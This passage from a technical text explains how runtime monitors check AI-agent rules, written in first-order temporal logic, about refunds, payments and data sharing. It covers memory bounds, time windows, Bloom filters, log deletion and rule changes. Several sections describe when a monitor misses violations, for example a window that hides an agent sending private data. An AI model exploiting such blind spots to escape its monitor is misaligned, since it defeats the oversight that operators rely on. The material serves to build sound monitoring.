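Raszyk and colleagues keep finite tables and use a program to rewrite any first-order database query as two safe-range queries. The first is a yes-or-no query that tests whether the original has infinitely many answers on the current data. If the original has only finitely many, the second query returns them. No program can decide whether a query has finitely many answers on every possible database, but a program can decide this for one given database.

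In their example, a shop wants to know, for each brand, which users gave all its products the same score. If a brand has no products, every conceivable user qualifies, so the first query checks for brands without products. The researchers translate both queries into SQL so that an ordinary database system can run them. In their tests on Amazon reviews and synthetic data, this approach was faster than earlier translations and tools that work with infinite relations.

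The translation preserves a query's meaning, including its mistakes. For the failed R1 query with the manager, and with all past approvals in one table, the first query only checks whether there is a refund. It would report an infinite answer at every refund, approved or not, and the author would still have to work out how to fix the original query. The method also assumes an infinite domain, so it may give wrong answers for a field with only a few possible values, such as yes or no. It was designed for a single database state. *Relaxing safety for metric first-order temporal logic via dynamic free variables* (2022) mentions an extension to temporal logic, but at that time nobody had formally verified it or built it into VeriMon, the monitor with a machine-checked algorithm.

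### Quantifying only over the current event

Bauer, Küster and Vegliach's logic for Android apps avoids infinite answers by definition, because its quantifiers range only over the few values in the current event. With the name of the event written after each group of variables, R3 becomes:

`ALWAYS ∀(v,x):send. ¬ONCE ∃(u,y):read. (y = x ∧ ¬(u = v))`

Whenever the agent sends item x to user v, it must not have already read x from another user's files. The rule's author doesn't need a safe-range test, but early verdicts remain undecidable even with this restriction.

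The drawback is that each variable has to come from an event at the right position. In MFOTL, the company can ask at any moment which customers joined at least 30 days ago and have had no security notice in the last 30 days:

`ONCE[30d,∞) sign_up(u) ∧ ¬ONCE[0,30d] notice(u)`

In the Android logic, the current event might not mention any of these customers, so it can't supply u. The rule's author has to start from each sign-up and look ahead for as long as the customer stays, which requires a future operator without a time limit.

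## Working out what the monitor must remember

The query for R1, `refund(o) ∧ ¬ONCE approve(o)`, covers the entire history, so a refund in December may depend on an approval in January. The service logs 1.825 billion events a year, most of them unrelated to approvals. *Efficient checking of temporal integrity constraints using bounded history encoding* introduced Chomicki's history encoding, which replaces the log with a few tables.

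### One table for each temporal operator

Toman's *Logical Data Expiration* describes any method of this kind by three parts: a starting memory, an update that computes the new memory from the old one and the newest events, and a query on the memory that replaces the original query on the log. Both queries must give the same answer after every event, however the log continues. A monitor that keeps the whole log meets this condition for every query, and one that keeps only the newest events meets it for queries without temporal operators.

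History encoding lies between these extremes. The monitor creates a table for each part of the query whose main operator is temporal, such as `ONCE A` or `A SINCE B`. Each table has a column for each free variable in that part, and its rows are the values that make the part true at the current position. For R1, a table called Approved, with the single column o, replaces `ONCE approve(o)`. The query becomes `refund(o) ∧ ¬Approved(o)`, which has no temporal operators.

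All tables start empty. After each event, the monitor refreshes them as follows:

| Operator | Rows of the new table |
|---|---|
| PREVIOUS A | The values that made A true at the previous position |
| A SINCE B | The values that make B true now, and the rows of the old table for which A is true now |
| ONCE B | The values that make B true now, and all rows of the old table |

The update for SINCE follows from an equivalence:

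`A SINCE B ≡ B ∨ (A ∧ PREVIOUS (A SINCE B))`

"A SINCE B" is true now exactly when B is true now, or when "A SINCE B" was true one position ago and A is still true. So if the old table was correct, the new one is too. Basin and colleagues use this definition. Toman's definition requires B to have held strictly before the present, so each row enters the table one position later. The two definitions give the same verdicts for R1, because no position contains both an approval and a refund.

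With a variable `u` for the user, the browsing rule from earlier contains `¬revoke(u) SINCE permit(u)`. The event `permit(Ana)` adds a row for Ana, and `revoke(Ana)` deletes it. No other event changes the row.

When one temporal operator is nested inside another, the monitor updates the inner operator's table first. The payee rule contains `ONCE ∃t. (result(t,p) ∧ PREVIOUS lookup(t))`, so it needs two tables. If the agent makes lookup 5 and the next event is result(5,Acme), the PREVIOUS table contains 5 at that event, so the ONCE table gains the row Acme. One position later, 5 is no longer in the PREVIOUS table, but Acme stays in the ONCE table.

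### Six events under R1

| Position | Event | Approved after the event | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approve(17) | 17 | |
| 1 | approve(18) | 17, 18 | |
| 2 | refund(17) | 17, 18 | |
| 3 | approve(17) | 17, 18 | |
| 4 | refund(19) | 17, 18 | Order 19 |
| 5 | approve(19) | 17, 18, 19 | |

The table does not record refunds. After position 5, nothing in it shows that the refund on order 19 came before the approval, so the monitor has to report the violation at position 4 or miss it.

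Toman gives two reasons why a monitor can discard data, and both apply in the example. The monitor can discard past refunds because no later verdict depends on them. The approval at position 3 does affect later refunds, but the monitor can discard it because the table already has a row for order 17 that gives the same answers. Many methods for discarding old data imitate garbage collection, which frees memory that a program can no longer reach. Such a method would keep both approvals of order 17, since a later query could reach either. According to Toman, removing this kind of duplicate is the crucial step towards a memory that doesn't grow with the length of the log.

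### Time windows and waiting positions

The waiting-period query for new payees contains `ONCE[24h,∞) known_payee(p)`, so the monitor must store how long ago each payee became known. It adds an age column to the table and increases the ages as time passes. An age can stop at 24 hours, because every greater age gives the same answer. For `ONCE[0,24h) pay(u,p)` in R2, the monitor deletes a row when its age reaches 24 hours.

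With timestamps in whole seconds, the age of a payee's row has 86,401 possible values, from 0 to 86,400. Toman points out that the number of possible ages stays fixed only if the clock advances by some minimum step. With timestamps of 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, a table could accumulate more and more different ages within a single second.

R4 depends on later events, so the monitor also has to store positions it hasn't finished checking. The algorithm of Basin and colleagues keeps each position until the 30-day window that starts there ends. At 5 million events a day, the number of stored positions grows to about 150 million over the first 30 days and then levels off, unless a filter has removed the events that R4 doesn't mention.

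### Growth with the number of data values

If the log and the rule contain n different data values, a table with k data columns can hold at most nᵏ different combinations of those values. A rule has a fixed number of tables, and each combination can have only a fixed number of ages. For rules about the past, memory therefore grows at most in proportion to nᵏ, where k is the largest number of data columns in any table.

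The bound that Basin and colleagues proved also covers rules that look a limited time ahead. Its condition on timestamps is that there is a limit to how many positions can share one. Their example of what goes wrong without this limit combines two conditions:

`(p(x) UNTIL[0,1) q(x)) ∧ (p′(x) UNTIL[0,2) q′(x))`

Suppose a million positions have the same timestamp and the next position is one second later. The monitor can settle the left-hand condition for all million positions, but it can't settle the right-hand one for another second. Until then it has to store a million results, even if the whole log contains only one data value. The service meets the condition, because its servers can process only a limited number of events per second.

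Toman calls an encoding bounded if its size doesn't depend on the number of positions in the log. R1's table qualifies. If managers approve the same 1,000 orders a million times each, the log has a billion events and the table has 1,000 rows. But the definition allows memory to depend on n, and n has no limit in a service that takes new orders every day.

If 1% of the service's events are approvals, each for a new order, R1's table gains 50,000 rows a day and has 18.25 million after a year. An order number takes only a few bytes, but the monitor also needs an index to find it quickly. At 64 bytes a row for both, the table takes about 1.2 GB after one year and 12 GB after ten. The complete log, also at 64 bytes per event, would take 117 GB a year. R3 needs more memory than R1 because it stores a row for every item that the agent reads from a user's files. If a fifth of all events are reads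 of new items, its table gains 365 million rows, or 23 GB, in a year.

Whether a rule has a bounded encoding in Toman's sense is a poor guide to how much memory the monitor needs. Toman shows that no bounded encoding exists for the question "Have there been more a's than b's?", because the monitor has to store the difference between the two counts, which can take more digits as the log grows. To check the rule that no user gets more refunds than the number of orders they have placed, the monitor must answer this question for each user. Yet an 8-byte counter would be large enough for billions of years of the service's events, and a program that counts events needs only 100,000 such counters, or 0.8 MB. R1 has a bounded encoding, but its table grows by more than 0.8 MB every day.

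### Tables of user pairs

A second column for users changes the scale of the worst case. Suppose the agent may share one user's calendar with another user only if the owner has allowed it:

`ALWAYS ∀u ∀v. (share(u,v) → ONCE allow(u,v))`

With 100,000 users, the table for `ONCE allow(u,v)` can reach 10 billion rows, or 640 GB at 64 bytes each. Each event adds at most one row, so at 5 million events a day, filling the table would take 2,000 days even if every event were a new permission. If each user allows 20 others to see their calendar, the table has 2 million rows and takes 128 MB. For a table like this, an estimate of how many pairs will occur is more useful to the company than the worst case.

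The worst case can arrive much sooner if the part inside the operator combines values from different events. Toman illustrates this with a log that contains one new value at each position: p(a₁), p(a₂), and so on up to p(aₙ). The formula printed with it is `ONCE (p(x₁) ∧ … ∧ p(xₖ))`, which doesn't reach the bound on this log. All k values have to occur at the same position, and each position has only one value, so the table has at most n rows. The example works if each p gets its own ONCE:

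`ONCE (ONCE p(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ONCE p(xₖ))`

At the last position, each inner part, such as `ONCE p(x₁)`, is true for all n values. The k variables can take these values independently, so the table has nᵏ rows. A log of 100 events and a formula with three variables produce a million rows. In the service, `ONCE (ONCE login(u) ∧ ONCE login(v))` would have 10 billion rows as soon as every user had logged in.

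The outer ONCE in this example is unnecessary. After two users have both logged in, it remains true that they have, so removing the outer ONCE doesn't change the formula's meaning. The monitor then needs only a table of the users who have logged in, with 100,000 rows. The original formula needs a larger table only because of how it is written.

Recursive rules also produce tables of pairs, such as the chain table for delegations. A single event can add many rows to this table. If 1,000 users have delegated to a planning agent and the planner then delegates to a buyer, the table gains 1,001 rows. Toman shows that recursion into the past still has a bounded encoding, but recursion into the future has none. The proof uses a query that follows a chain one link per position. To answer it, the monitor would have to count the positions that have gone by, even while the log contains no data.

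A monitor may need still more memory if the rule language lets formulas name points in time directly. Toman gives the example of checking whether exactly the same set of values was present at two different times. The monitor has to keep one copy of every set that has occurred, which with 20 possible values could mean more than a million sets. In general, the upper bound on memory for such languages is a tower of exponentials that can grow taller with each nested quantifier. Basin and colleagues therefore consider MFOTL the better choice for monitoring whenever it can express the rule and their monitor can handle the formula.

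### Why R1's memory has to grow

Any correct monitor for R1 needs memory that grows with the number of possible orders, because the argument that ruled out finite automata for R1 applies to every monitor. With n possible orders, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of approved orders. The monitor's memory contents must be different for each set, or it will misclassify some refund, so it needs at least n bits.

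Compression can't get the monitor below this limit, because the proof holds however the monitor stores its data. But the limit is far below the size of the table. Suppose the company took 36.5 million orders in its first year and managers approved half of them. The monitor would need at least 36.5 million bits, or about 4.6 MB, whereas the table takes 1.2 GB. The monitor could use much less memory than the table, but it would still need more with every new order.

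The proof also depends on any order being refundable at any time. If orders cannot be refunded after 90 days, the monitor only has to distinguish between sets of orders from the last 90 days.

The same reasoning works for other rules. The monitor must distinguish two logs if some continuation would break the rule after one but not the other. For the browsing rule with a single user, there are only two situations to tell apart, so one bit of memory is enough.

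### Growth that comes from the method

Some monitors grow even when the rule doesn't require it. Bauer and colleagues compared their automaton monitor, which starts submonitors for individual data values, with a monitor that rewrites the rule after each event. For each rule, they generated five random logs of 100 events and tracked the number of states in the automaton monitor and the length of the rewriting monitor's current formula. These units aren't directly comparable, so how each monitor's size changes over a log is more informative than the size itself.

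The largest difference came from a rule in which meeting a condition creates a permanent duty. After the condition was met, the rewriting monitor added another copy of that duty at every event, although one copy was enough. The automaton monitor stayed roughly the same size because the program that built its automata usually turned equivalent formulas into the same automaton. For two other rules, the two monitors' curves had similar shapes, and the automaton monitor was mostly smaller.

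Both monitors' memory use grew on a fourth rule, which requires a later event for each value in the log. If the first event contains the values 1 and 2 and the second contains 3, 4 and 5, the monitor has to remember all five until the required events arrive. R5 works the same way, because the monitor has to remember each complaint until someone answers it. If complaints are never answered, memory use grows as new ones arrive. Bauer and colleagues conclude that no monitoring method can avoid this growth for such rules.

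A log of 100 events covers less than two seconds of the service's activity. The experiments can reveal a monitor that adds something to its memory at every step, but they provide little evidence about memory use after months.

For rules that don't require the monitor's memory to grow, Bauer and colleagues also give an upper limit on the size of their automaton monitor. Apart from a constant factor, the limit is mᵈ · 2ᶜ, where m is the number of actions at the current position, d is the depth to which quantifiers are nested, and c is the number of parts in the rule, including their negations. With one action per position, mᵈ is 1 and the limit depends only on the rule, but 20 parts still allow about a million states. They had not investigated whether a program can determine from a rule alone if the monitor's memory must grow.

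### No procedure that always stores the minimum

No program can find, for every rule in first-order temporal logic, the smallest memory a monitor needs to check it. Toman shows that this limit applies to any query language in which it is undecidable whether a query can ever have an answer, and first-order temporal logic is one of these languages.

A variation on R1 shows why. Let S be a statement about the events at the current position that doesn't mention refunds or approvals, and consider this query:

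`refund(o) ∧ ¬ONCE approve(o) ∧ S`

If no events can make S true, the query never has an answer, and the smallest memory is empty. If some events can make S true, the monitor has to remember approvals, because a refund on order 17 may arrive together with those events. If a procedure always kept the smallest memory, its memory would therefore change after the single event approve(17) exactly when S can be true. Checking for that change would decide whether an arbitrary first-order statement can be true of a finite set of events, which is impossible by Trakhtenbrot's theorem.

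For a particular rule, however, a person can often find a compact memory and use the counting argument to prove that nothing much smaller would work. History encoding guarantees correct answers and a bound on the memory's size, but it doesn't try to minimize that size, so it may store rows that no future verdict will depend on.

### Rules added later

The tables work only for the rules the monitor built them for. R1's table lists the approved orders, but not when managers approved them. If the company decides after a year that a refund needs an approval from the last 90 days, the monitor can't check this from the table. Toman notes that first-order queries can describe any finite collection of data completely, so a monitor that had to be ready for every query a later rule might use couldn't discard anything.

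The company therefore has a reason to archive the full log even though the monitor doesn't need it. When it adds a rule, it can replay the archive to fill the new tables. If it starts with empty tables instead, the monitor will treat every earlier approval as missing. For the 90-day rule, the resulting false alarms end after 90 days, when the old approvals would have expired anyway. If the company installs R1 itself on a running service without replaying the log, false alarms can continue for as long as customers get refunds on orders approved before the monitor started.

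## Keeping the memory bounded over months

The memory for R1 has to grow with the number of orders, so a company that wants to limit it must either change the rule or accept some wrong verdicts. R1 alone gives little reason to do either, because its table gains 1.2 GB a year and fits in an ordinary server's memory for a long time. But R3's table gains 23 GB a year, and a company may have dozens of rules like it.

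### Approvals that expire

The simplest change is to put a time window on the approval:

`ALWAYS ∀o. (refund(o) → ONCE[0,30d] approve(o))`

The monitor now deletes an approval's row once it is more than 30 days old. At 50,000 approvals a day, the table levels off at 1.5 million rows, or 96 MB. Finding the expired rows takes little work. The 2015 monitor of Basin and colleagues keeps one small table per timestamp, in time order, so the expired tables are always at the front of the list.

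If managers approve the same order twice, the monitor needs to store only the newer approval, because the older one expires first. For the waiting period on new payees, `ONCE[24h,∞) known_payee(p)`, it needs only the oldest lookup, so Basin and colleagues suggest removing the younger rows. When a window has limits at both ends, the monitor may have to store several ages for one order. Suppose a refund must come at least one day and at most 30 days after an approval, and order 17 has one approval from 29 days ago and another from an hour ago. Only the older approval allows a refund today, but it will have expired in two days, when the monitor will need the newer one.

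Adding the window changes which payments the rule allows. If a manager approves a refund on 1 March and the agent pays it on 1 April, 31 days later, R1 allows the payment and the new rule doesn't. Some companies will want this, because the reasons for an approval can go out of date. Ferrando tested an expiry rule on an agent that responds to security incidents with the help of a small language model. The monitor blocked the agent's destructive repair step both when the approval was missing and when it had expired. Each case was run only once, so the test shows that the mechanism works but not how often it would block an agent in practice.

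A window does more harm for R3. R3's violation query looks for an earlier read, so a deleted row hides a violation rather than causing a false alarm. A 30-day window would keep R3's table at 30 million rows, or about 1.9 GB. But if the agent reads an item from Ana's files in January and sends it to Ben in March, the monitor reports nothing, even though the item is still private.

A window also limits only time. Faymonville, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2017) point out in *Real-time Stream-based Monitoring* that a single window can contain any number of values, so a window alone doesn't guarantee a memory limit. If a faulty agent approves 50 million orders in an hour, all 50 million rows stay in the table for 30 days. To guarantee a limit, the company has to enforce a minimum time between events. With one event per position and at least 10 milliseconds between events, 30 days can hold at most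 259 million events. If all of them were approvals, the table would take 16.6 GB, which is the guaranteed limit. The 96 MB figure is a forecast that assumes normal behaviour.

### Approvals that a refund uses up

Instead of waiting for an approval to expire, the monitor can delete it when a refund uses it. The violation query becomes:

`refund(o) ∧ ¬PREVIOUS (¬refund(o) SINCE approve(o))`

The part in brackets means someone approved order o and the agent hasn't refunded it since. A refund makes this condition false as soon as it happens, so without PREVIOUS, the monitor would report every refund, approved or not.

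Suppose the agent carries out 99% of approved refunds within a day. The table then holds at most 50,000 rows from the last day, plus 500 unused approvals from each earlier day. After a year, it has about 230,000 rows, or 15 MB. The unused approvals still accumulate, so the table has no fixed limit. Adding the 30-day window removes those older than 30 days and leaves about 65,000 rows, or 4 MB.

The new rule allows one refund per approval. If a customer returns two items from the same order a week apart, the second refund needs a new approval. Approving the order twice in advance doesn't help, because the table has only one row for the order and the first refund deletes it. A company that often pays refunds in parts would have to number the refunds and approve each one separately.

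It could also choose a different closing event, such as close(o) at the end of the return period:

`refund(o) ∧ ¬(¬close(o) SINCE approve(o))`

This allows any number of refunds until the order closes. If the agent never refunds a closed order, the verdicts are the same as for R1. If it does, the monitor reports a violation, which is probably what the company wants. The amount of memory saved depends on how soon orders close. With a return period of 90 days, the table holds about 4.5 million rows.

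Sometimes a closing event saves memory without changing the meaning at all. The query for complaints that have gone unanswered for at least 14 days was `ONCE[14d,∞) complain(k) ∧ ¬ONCE answer(k)`. It needs one table of all complaints and another of all answers. If every complaint has its own number and answers come only after complaints, this query finds the same complaints:

`¬answer(k) SINCE[14d,∞) complain(k)`

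Its single table contains only the open complaints. With 5,000 complaints a day and an average of two days until an answer, it has about 10,000 rows, while the two tables together have 3.65 million after a year. A monitor that builds its tables from the formula won't make this reduction by itself, because the reduction depends on facts about complaints that the formula doesn't contain.

### Counts and sums

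R2 allows at most 3 payments per user in 24 hours. To check it, the monitor needs to store only the times of each user's last three payments. If the oldest of the three was made less than 24 hours before a new payment, the new one is at least the fourth in the window and breaks the rule. In the earlier example, the oldest stored payment was 23 hours old when Ana made her fourth, so the fourth payment broke the rule.

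For 100,000 users, the monitor stores at most 300,000 payment times. As long as everyone keeps to the limit, this saves no memory over storing every payment in the window, because the window contains at most three per user. But if an agent gets stuck in a loop and makes 10,000 payments in an hour, the monitor uses no extra memory. It still reports each payment above the limit, but the company can't use it to find out how many payments were in the window.

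Other aggregates need different amounts of memory, and a sliding window usually makes them more expensive:

| Aggregate | Over the whole log | Over a sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| Count, with a cap of k | A number up to k + 1 | The last k times |
| Exact count | One number | The time of every event |
| Sum | One number | Every amount and its time |
| Average | A sum and a count | Every amount and its time |
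| Maximum | One number | Every amount that no later one has equalled or exceeded |
| Median | Every amount | Every amount and its time |

Each entry is for one user. Basin and colleagues use the small running totals in the middle column when they scan a stored table. A count or sum takes one number, and an average takes two. They note that an arbitrary aggregate may require all the values. The totals speed up the calculation but don't replace the stored table, because the monitor needs the amount of each old payment to subtract it when it leaves the window. For the cap of $10,000 in 31 days, the monitor must still store each withdrawal for 31 days.

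It can avoid this by dividing the window into intervals and storing one partial result for each. *Real-time Stream-based Monitoring* introduces a rule language, RTLola, that works this way. The method requires that the aggregate for two consecutive stretches of the log can be computed from the aggregates for each stretch, which is true of sums and counts but not medians. An average works if the monitor stores the sum and the count and divides only at the end. In an example from *FPGA Stream-Monitoring of Real-time Properties* (2020), the speed readings 10.0 and 10.1 fall into the same interval, so the monitor stores only the pair (20.1, 2).

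Daily totals save the service memory only if events are frequent enough. If each user makes ten withdrawals a month, the exact table has about a million rows, while daily sums could take up to 3.1 million entries. A cap on all of a user's actions in 31 days would require 155 million rows in the exact table, but still only 3.1 million entries for daily counts.

RTLola gives verdicts at fixed times, and its results can be exact when those times coincide with the ends of the intervals. A monitor that uses daily totals to check a 31-day cap at every event can be wrong at noon, because half of the oldest day is outside the window. It may report a user who is within the limit if it includes the whole day, or miss one who is over the limit if it leaves the day out.

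### Deleting old events whatever the rules say

Many companies delete log data after a fixed period without considering the rules. With a 90-day limit, the service's log would level off at 450 million events, or 29 GB, instead of growing by 117 GB a year. If the monitor keeps its own tables, deleting old log data doesn't affect its verdicts on the rules it already checks. But if the company checks rules by querying the stored log, or also deletes rows from the monitor's tables after 90 days, some verdicts will be wrong.

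Toman states that no program can determine in advance, for every first-order query, whether 90 days of history are enough. The query `refund(o) ∧ ¬ONCE approve(o) ∧ S` from the argument about minimal memory shows why. It depends on old approvals only if some events can make S true, and no program can determine that for every S.

The company can still use a cautious test that accepts a query if every operator that looks back has an upper time limit and the limits of nested operators add up to no more than 90 days. R2 passes this test, while R1 and R3 fail. The test would also reject some harmless queries.

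Toman adds that a system can detect, while evaluating a query, that it needs deleted data, and report an error instead of an answer. This is more useful for R1 than for R3. For R1, the monitor can settle every refund whose approval is still in the log. For the few others, it can return "unknown", and an employee can look for the approval elsewhere. For R3, the monitor can give a definite answer only if the log contains a forbidden read. For every harmless message, it would have to warn that a relevant read may have been deleted. Employees would soon ignore a warning that comes with almost every message, but without it they couldn't tell from the output that R3 no longer covers older reads.

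Deleting events by type as well as age avoids much of this. Toman describes retention rules by Jensen and colleagues that specify which rows of each table to keep or remove, based on age and contents. The company could keep approvals indefinitely and delete everything else after 90 days. R1 would then stay exact, but for R3 the company would also have to keep reads indefinitely.

### Sets that are only approximately right

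A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom proposed in 1970, stores a set in much less space than a table, but lookups are sometimes wrong. It is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add order 17, the monitor computes several positions from the number 17 and sets the bits there to 1. To look up an order, it computes that order's positions and treats the order as approved if all of those bits are 1. Other orders may have set the same bits, so the monitor can mistake an unapproved order for an approved one, but never the reverse.

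At an error rate of 1%, a Bloom filter needs about 9.6 bits per entry. A year's 18.25 million approvals would take 22 MB instead of 1.2 GB. *Algorithms for Massive Data* (2023) explains that the error rate holds only until the filter reaches its design capacity. If the company builds a filter for one year of approvals and keeps using it for a second, the error rate rises from 1% to about 16%.

Before accepting any errors, the company should check whether its order numbers are consecutive. If they are, the monitor can store one bit per order and set it to 1 when a manager approves the order. A year's orders then take 4.6 MB, which is the minimum for any exact monitor and less than the Bloom filter uses. A Bloom filter makes more sense for long or irregular values, such as account numbers and email addresses.

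Whether an error hides a violation or causes a false alarm depends on whether the query negates the stored fact. R1 looks for refunds that are *not* approved, so a false "approved" hides a violation. Suppose users can withdraw from the service permanently, and the agent may not browse for them afterwards. The query is `browse(u) ∧ ONCE revoke(u)`, and a false "revoked" raises a false alarm. For missing entries the effects are reversed:

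| Error in the monitor's memory | "Approved", which the query negates | "Revoked", which the query doesn't negate |
|---|---|---|
| A true entry is missing, for example because of a window or deletion by age | False alarm | Missed violation |
| The memory contains a false entry, for example because of a Bloom filter | Missed violation | False alarm |

The errors also recur on the same values, because a filter gives the same answer for a value as long as the filter's bits stay the same. With 100,000 users and a 1% error rate, about 1,000 users would appear to have revoked access, and the monitor would raise an alarm every time the agent browsed for one of them. In R1, about 1% of unapproved orders would look approved, and the monitor would miss every refund on them.

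The company can remove the false alarms by checking each "revoked" answer against an exact list on disk. Few users revoke access, so most lookups need only the filter. Bloom's example was a hyphenation program that needed the disk only for the minority of words that simple rules didn't cover. For R1 the filter avoids almost no disk checks, because nearly every refund has an approval and so needs the second check.

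An ordinary Bloom filter can't handle closing events because it can't delete entries, although some variants can. For a 30-day window, the monitor can use a separate filter for each day and discard the oldest. Each lookup then has to check 30 filters, and if each has a 1% error rate, the chance of at least one false "approved" is 26%. Lowering this to about 1% requires roughly 17 bits per entry in each filter, or 3 MB for the 1.5 million approvals.

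*Retouched Bloom Filters* describes how to remove selected false entries by setting some bits back to 0, which also removes some true entries at random. If the bits are chosen at random, the combined error rate stays the same, while better choices remove more false entries than true ones. In R1, the company would miss fewer unapproved refunds but get some false alarms. To find the false entries, however, it would first need an exact list of approvals to compare with.

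### New rules on a running service

Changing a rule, like adding one, can fail because the monitor may have discarded the history it needs. Toman describes a system that keeps the last five states of a database and now has to keep the last ten. It must stop deleting for five time units, and during that time it can reliably answer only the queries that the old limit allowed. If the service widens its window for approvals from 30 to 90 days, its table of approvals takes 60 days to cover the new window. Ten days after the change, the table goes back only 40 days, so a refund with a 45-day-old approval would cause a false alarm. Until the table covers all 90 days, the company should either keep applying the 30-day rule or treat refunds with no approval in the table as undecided.

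A cap has the opposite problem, because a monitor that starts with empty counts may miss violations until a full window has passed. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) describes RTLola windows that give no result until the monitor has run for the window's full length. In its example, a five-second window gives no result for the first four seconds. This avoids misleading counts, but a rule with a 31-day window would have no verdicts for the first month.

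Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider (2026), in *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors*, examine when a monitor can switch to a new rule using only what it has stored. They consider monitors that keep separate information for each part of the formula, as MonPoly does, and rules about the past without variables. One of their examples requires a company to notify the user within 30 days of processing data:

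`¬(¬notify SINCE(30d,∞) process)`

The monitor stores the time of the earliest processing not yet followed by a notification. If the law shortens the deadline to 15 days, that stored time is still enough, so the monitor can switch immediately. Switching from the 15-day rule to a longer deadline may fail, because a monitor for the 15-day rule can save memory by treating all delays of more than 15 days since processing alike. It then can't distinguish a 16-day delay from a 29-day one.

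A different new rule might require that each notification be followed by another within 30 days. Hublet and colleagues compare two logs that end on day 30. One contains only a notification on day 0, and the other contains no notification. Neither contains any processing, so the old monitor has stored the same information for both. If day 31 passes without a notification, only the first log violates the new rule, so the monitor can't switch to that rule correctly using what it has stored.

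In general, switching monitors is possible exactly when any two logs that leave the same information in the old monitor would also leave the same information in the new one. This resembles Ferrando's condition for filtered logs, with the monitor's memory in place of the filter.

The same test works for R1 and the version in which a refund uses up the approval. After approve(17), R1's table contains order 17 whether or not the agent has made the refund. The new version allows a refund only if the agent hasn't already made one, so the company can't switch to it from R1 without the log. It can't switch back without the log either. The refund deletes order 17 from the new version's table, leaving the table as it would be if nobody had ever approved the order, but R1 allows another refund only if someone did.

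The way a rule is written can determine whether it can be changed later. Hublet and colleagues point out that `ONCE P ∨ ONCE Q` and `ONCE (P ∨ Q)` mean the same, but a monitor for the longer formula stores separately whether P and Q have occurred. Suppose refunds need an approval from either a manager or an automatic check. If the monitor keeps a separate table for each, the company can later decide that only managers' approvals count, which it couldn't do with a combined table that doesn't record where each approval came from. Separate tables take more memory if many orders have both approvals, and the company may never make that change.

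For rules without variables, a program can decide whether a switch is possible, but this can require a lot of computation in the worst case. Without time windows, the problem is PSPACE-complete, like the prefix problem. With windows and whole-number timestamps, it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. With real-valued time, it is still decidable, but the worst-case running time exceeds any fixed tower of exponentials. Hublet and colleagues leave rules with variables for future work. They cite an algorithm by Yuan that correctly performs some switches in MonPoly but misses other possible ones. For a service like this one, replaying the archived log remains the safer method.

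The table compares the compromises after one year.

| Compromise | Memory saved | Meaning lost |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day window on approvals | 1.2 GB falls to 96 MB | Older approvals no longer count |
| A refund uses up its approval | 1.2 GB falls to 15 MB | One approval no longer covers several refunds |
| Both together | 1.2 GB falls to 4 MB | Both of these |
| Last three payment times for R2 | At most 300,000 times, even if an agent pays in a loop | The number of payments above the limit |
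| Daily counts for a 31-day cap on actions | 155 million rows fall to 3.1 million counts | Up to a day's precision at the edge of the window |
| Deleting all events after 90 days | 117 GB falls to 29 GB | False alarms for R1, missed violations for R3 |
| Bloom filter for approvals, 1% error | 1.2 GB falls to 22 MB | About 1% of unapproved refunds go unreported |
| No archive of the log | 117 GB a year | New rules may lack the history they need |

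## Choosing an evaluation method

A monitor also has to keep up with incoming events. The example service produces an average of 58 events a second, so a single monitor has about 17 milliseconds to process each one. The three main ways to evaluate first-order rules use finite tables, binary decision diagrams, or a separate small automaton for each value. On the same rule and log, their running times can differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

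A short log is enough to compare them. Managers have approved orders 17 and 18, and the next event is refund(19), which violates R1.

### Finite tables and joins

To evaluate the query `refund(o) ∧ ¬ONCE approve(o)`, MonPoly builds a refund table from the new event, with one row for order 19. Its stored table of approvals contains orders 17 and 18. MonPoly removes every refund whose order appears in the approvals table and reports the one that remains, order 19.

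R3 needs a join, which combines rows from two tables when they agree on their shared columns. If the agent sends item 12 to Ben, the monitor has to find which users' files the agent read item 12 from. An index on the item column finds these rows almost immediately. But *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic* (2020) says that MonPoly and the original VeriMon compared every row of one table with every row of the other. R3's table of reads has 365 million rows after a year. Even at 10 nanoseconds per comparison, checking one message this way would take 3.7 seconds, more than 200 times the average time available.

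How a formula is written also affects the size of the tables. Basin and colleagues recommend replacing `∃x. (p(x,y) ∧ q(z))` with the equivalent `(∃x. p(x,y)) ∧ q(z)`. Suppose p has 1,000 rows with 10 different values of y, and q has 100 rows. Evaluating the original formula creates an intermediate table of 100,000 rows and then reduces it to 1,000, while evaluating the rewritten formula produces the 1,000 rows directly.

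Rewriting doesn't help with some joins of three tables. Suppose the company looks for three users who share their calendars in a circle:

`Share(a,b) ∧ Share(b,c) ∧ Share(c,a)`

Share is the table of current permissions. If 1,000 users each share calendars with a support account in both directions, and with nobody else, no three accounts form a circle. A monitor that joins two tables at a time first collects all 1,001,000 paths of two links, almost all from one user through the support account to another, and then discards every one when it joins the third table. A multi-way join avoids this by choosing values for one variable at a time and checking each choice against all the tables that use that variable. Its intermediate results never have more rows than the largest input table or the final result, whichever is larger.

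### A monitor with a machine-checked proof

*Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider and Traytel, 2019) proves the correctness of VeriMon, a monitor that runs a simplified version of MonPoly's algorithm. The proof, checked by the program Isabelle, shows that every answer VeriMon reports is correct, however the log continues. It also shows that if an answer for a recorded position is correct in every continuation, VeriMon eventually reports it. The theorem allows VeriMon to wait for more events before it reports a violation that is already unavoidable.

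The 2020 paper presents VeriMon+, which adds counts, sums, multi-way joins and faster handling of time windows. The original VeriMon keeps a table for each timestamp in the window and updates all of them at every event. VeriMon+ also keeps a single lookup structure of the rows that are still valid. In the paper's example, the values a, b and c enter at time 1, and an event at time 2 invalidates a. VeriMon+ deletes a from the lookup structure but leaves the table for time 1 unchanged. When that table enters the window at time 3, the monitor reports only b and c.

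The proof covers the algorithm but not the programs that read the formula and the log, or the roughly 170 lines of code that connect them to it. The proof has still been useful for testing other tools. The researchers ran MonPoly and VeriMon+ on random formulas and logs, and found several kinds of input on which MonPoly was wrong. One involved the largest or smallest value in a window that excludes the present, such as a user's highest payment from at least a day ago. MonPoly updated its data incorrectly when values left the window.

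VeriMon+ isn't always faster than MonPoly. The researchers timed both on random logs that covered 60 time units, with a limit of 60 seconds per run:

| Query | Events, approximately | MonPoly | VeriMon+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join of three events within 10 time units | 6,000 | 0.1 s, 7 MB | 0.2 s, 12 MB |
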